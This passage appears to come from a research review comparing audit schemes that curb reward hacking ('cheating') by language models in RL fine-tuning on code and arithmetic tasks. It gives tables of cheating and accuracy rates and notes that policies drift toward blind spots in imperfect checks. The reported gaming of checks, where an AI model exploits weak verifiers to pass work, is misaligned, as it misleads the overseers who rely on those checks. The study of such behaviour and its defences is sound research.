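| Group-level correction | 2.19% | 39.77% | 1,429 |
| Low-pass audits | 0.08% | 43.24% | 1,403 |
| Full audit | 0.12% | 48.05% | 5,089 |

The runs in the second and third rows directly test the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation. With the division, the earlier calculation for a single group gave an average push close to zero, and training matched this fairly well, with cheating falling only from about 25% to 19%. Without the division, cheating stayed below 1% in all three seeds. The run with the division had only one seed, but the gap is large.

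The group-level correction brought late cheating down to between 0.35% and 2.19% in Countdown-Code. In LeetCode the figures were 0.12%, 3.44% and 0.16%.

The group-level correction also worked with fewer checks. When Li and colleagues cut the LeetCode audit budget to 10% of passing answers, the correction held late cheating to 0.82% in a single run. Low-pass audits failed in both seeds, with late cheating of 40% and 45%. Low-pass audits with the 3.1-fold correction described earlier did suppress cheating at this budget.

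A scaled audit also works only as well as the full audit it approximates. When Li and colleagues scaled the corrections so that a cheat earned the same reward on average as an ordinary failure, late cheating in Countdown-Code was 14.73%. Full audits that gave cheats the same reward as ordinary failures were also unreliable. In LeetCode, cheating remained at 21%, 1% and 8% in three seeds under these audits, while full audits with a lower reward of −2.5 eliminated it.

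In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of the average push on cheating answers, calculated before training, correctly predicted whether cheating would nearly disappear or persist. This included 13 of the 16 runs for which the researchers had recorded the prediction in advance. The size of the push predicted the outcome less reliably. In one LeetCode test, a scheme designed to make the push more negative ended with 48% cheating, compared with 31% for low-pass audits.

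### Separating a wrong target from a noisy one

The scaled schemes suppressed cheating in Countdown-Code, but their models solved fewer new problems. Li and colleagues tested each final model on 1,000 unseen problems, with eight answers per problem. The table compares each scheme's accuracy with that of low-pass audits and gives the difference in percentage points.

| Scheme | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
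|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled per answer, not divided | −6.1 | −11.8 | −7.3 |
| Group-level correction | −8.0 | −11.5 | −10.0 |
| Full audit | +2.1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |

The correction ended 10.1, 11.5 and 7.8 points below the full audit, even though it reproduces the full audit on average. The full audit's advantages being a poor target can't explain this gap, because the full audit should then have lost accuracy too. The loss must come from the random choice of groups and the larger weight on each audited group, which are what differ between the two.

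A second control kept the same target and expected number of checks but used the audit probabilities described earlier, which fall as the number of passing answers rises. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to within 1.2 points of low-pass audits. This run had one seed, and setting its probabilities took extra labels. Even so, two schemes with the same average correction gave very different results, as expected if noise causes the loss of accuracy.

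The evidence on scaling each answer separately is less clear, because that scheme ran without the division and the full audit ran with it. Li and colleagues did not train a full audit without the division, but they did run low-pass audits without it. In the two seeds they tested, accuracy was 14.0 and 9.4 points higher with those audits than with scaled per-answer audits, so removing the division does not explain the loss.

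Unfinished answers do not explain the gaps either. Under the scaled schemes, some answers ran past the 2,048-token limit, as many as 23% in one run of the group-level correction. When Li and colleagues let the models continue these answers to 4,096 tokens, only 9 of 1,779 became correct for per-answer scaling and 7 of 1,863 for the group-level correction, so the gaps hardly changed.

These controls rule out the full audit's target as the cause, but they cannot separate the effect of noisy updates from distortion from gradient clipping and AdamW. Repeating the runs with plain gradient descent and no clipping could help distinguish the two, if training remained stable.

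The group-level correction did not detectably reduce accuracy on LeetCode. But accuracy on unseen problems barely changed even when half of the answers involved cheating, so this test could easily have missed a loss.

### Corrections with a fixed length

Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B with LoRA on a digit-substitution task in which the cheap check looks at only part of the answer. Each run had 20 rounds of 16 outputs, and every accepted answer had the same chance of an audit. The table shows the average over five seeds on test prompts:

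| Training | Audit probability | Correct | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With unprojected correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With unprojected correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

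With the projected correction, about a quarter of the checks (72 per run on average instead of 293) gave almost the same result as a full audit. Projection helped mainly early in training. Under full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it, but the unprojected correction was slightly ahead by the end of training. Each model answered only 32 test prompts, four times each, so small differences between the rows mean little.

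These results provide little evidence about inverse-probability scaling itself. Before applying a correction, the code rescales it to the length of AdamW's own step, subject to a minimum length. All accepted answers had the same audit probability p, so dividing by p multiplied the whole correction by a constant. The rescaling then removed that constant, so the updates would have been the same without the division.

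Using only the direction of the correction works if audits catch a cheat in most batches. At the starting model's cheating rate, a batch of 16 contains about six cheats, and a 25% audit rate catches at least one of them about 83% of the time. A 1% audit rate would do so only about 6% of the time. The other batches would contain no correction, and the few corrections could not make up for them because each would be no larger than an ordinary step.

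Li and colleagues had much less success with the projected correction on Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the policy within one step when they trained all the model's parameters. With their adaptation to AdamW, late cheating was 64.80%, compared with 15.20% without projection. The method, the task and the number of trained parameters all differed from the original experiment, so it is unclear which difference caused the failure.

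### A later test with 5% of outputs checked

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more direct test of correct weighting, in which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was fine-tuned on arithmetic with RLOO, using three seeds for each method and checking rate. When 5% of outputs were checked and their labels simply replaced the original reward, final accuracy was 32.0%. With 20% checked, it was only 44.8%. One method with correct weighting reached 98.1% with 5% of outputs checked, compared with 98.2% when every output was checked.

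That method used 1,288 checks during training instead of 25,600, or about a twentieth as many. It also relied on a reward model that had needed 4,096 labels beforehand, which brought the total to 5,384, about a fifth of 25,600. A method that used only checked outputs, at a checking rate of 20%, needed about as many labels and learned somewhat more slowly.

This experiment showed no loss even though it checked rewards less often than Countdown-Code did, at a rate of 5% rather than 28%. For a correction of a given size, random checking adds about seven times as much variance at the lower rate. The reward model trained on checked labels may have kept the corrections small, and the task may also have been easier. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to any one cause.

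### What the comparisons hold fixed

| Study | Parameters | Training steps | Seeds | Lowest audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 | 2–3 | 2% |
| Li and colleagues, LeetCode | 4 billion | 40 | 1–3 | 10% |
| Li and colleagues, Countdown-Code | 3 billion | 40 | 1–3 | 28% |
| Moya and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* | 0.5 billion | 200 | 3 | 5% |

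The studies hold different things constant, so they address different questions. Wang and colleagues fix the expected fine, but the number of checks, the noise and the expected reward all change with the audit probability. Moya and colleagues fix the number of outputs and the rule for setting the correction's length, so fewer audits mean less information but not larger corrections. The arithmetic experiment compares ways of using checks made at the same rate, which isolates the benefit of correct weighting. Only Li and colleagues separate the effect of the choice of target from that of randomness, because they compare random audits with a full audit that has the same average advantages.

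The largest factor used to scale a correction was 20, in the arithmetic experiment, far below the 100 that a 1% audit requires. Wang and colleagues audited 2% of outputs but scaled only the fines.

Short runs can also be misleading. In one LeetCode run, Li and colleagues audited 10% of passing answers and used a heavier, unscaled penalty of −11.5. Cheating fell to 2% about halfway through, rose to 10% by the end of the 40 steps, and reached 45% within ten steps when they continued training with a fresh optimizer. The scaled schemes may suppress cheating for longer, but nobody has trained them long enough on these tasks to know.

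The evidence for some differences is also modest because there are only three seeds. When each seed counts as one observation, the accuracy gap between low-pass audits and per-answer scaling has a p-value of 0.040 on unseen problems and 0.055 in training.

The checks in these experiments gave prompt results and could have been run on every output, unlike checks by human experts. Li and colleagues treat their thorough check as reliable and warn that training against a check with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots.
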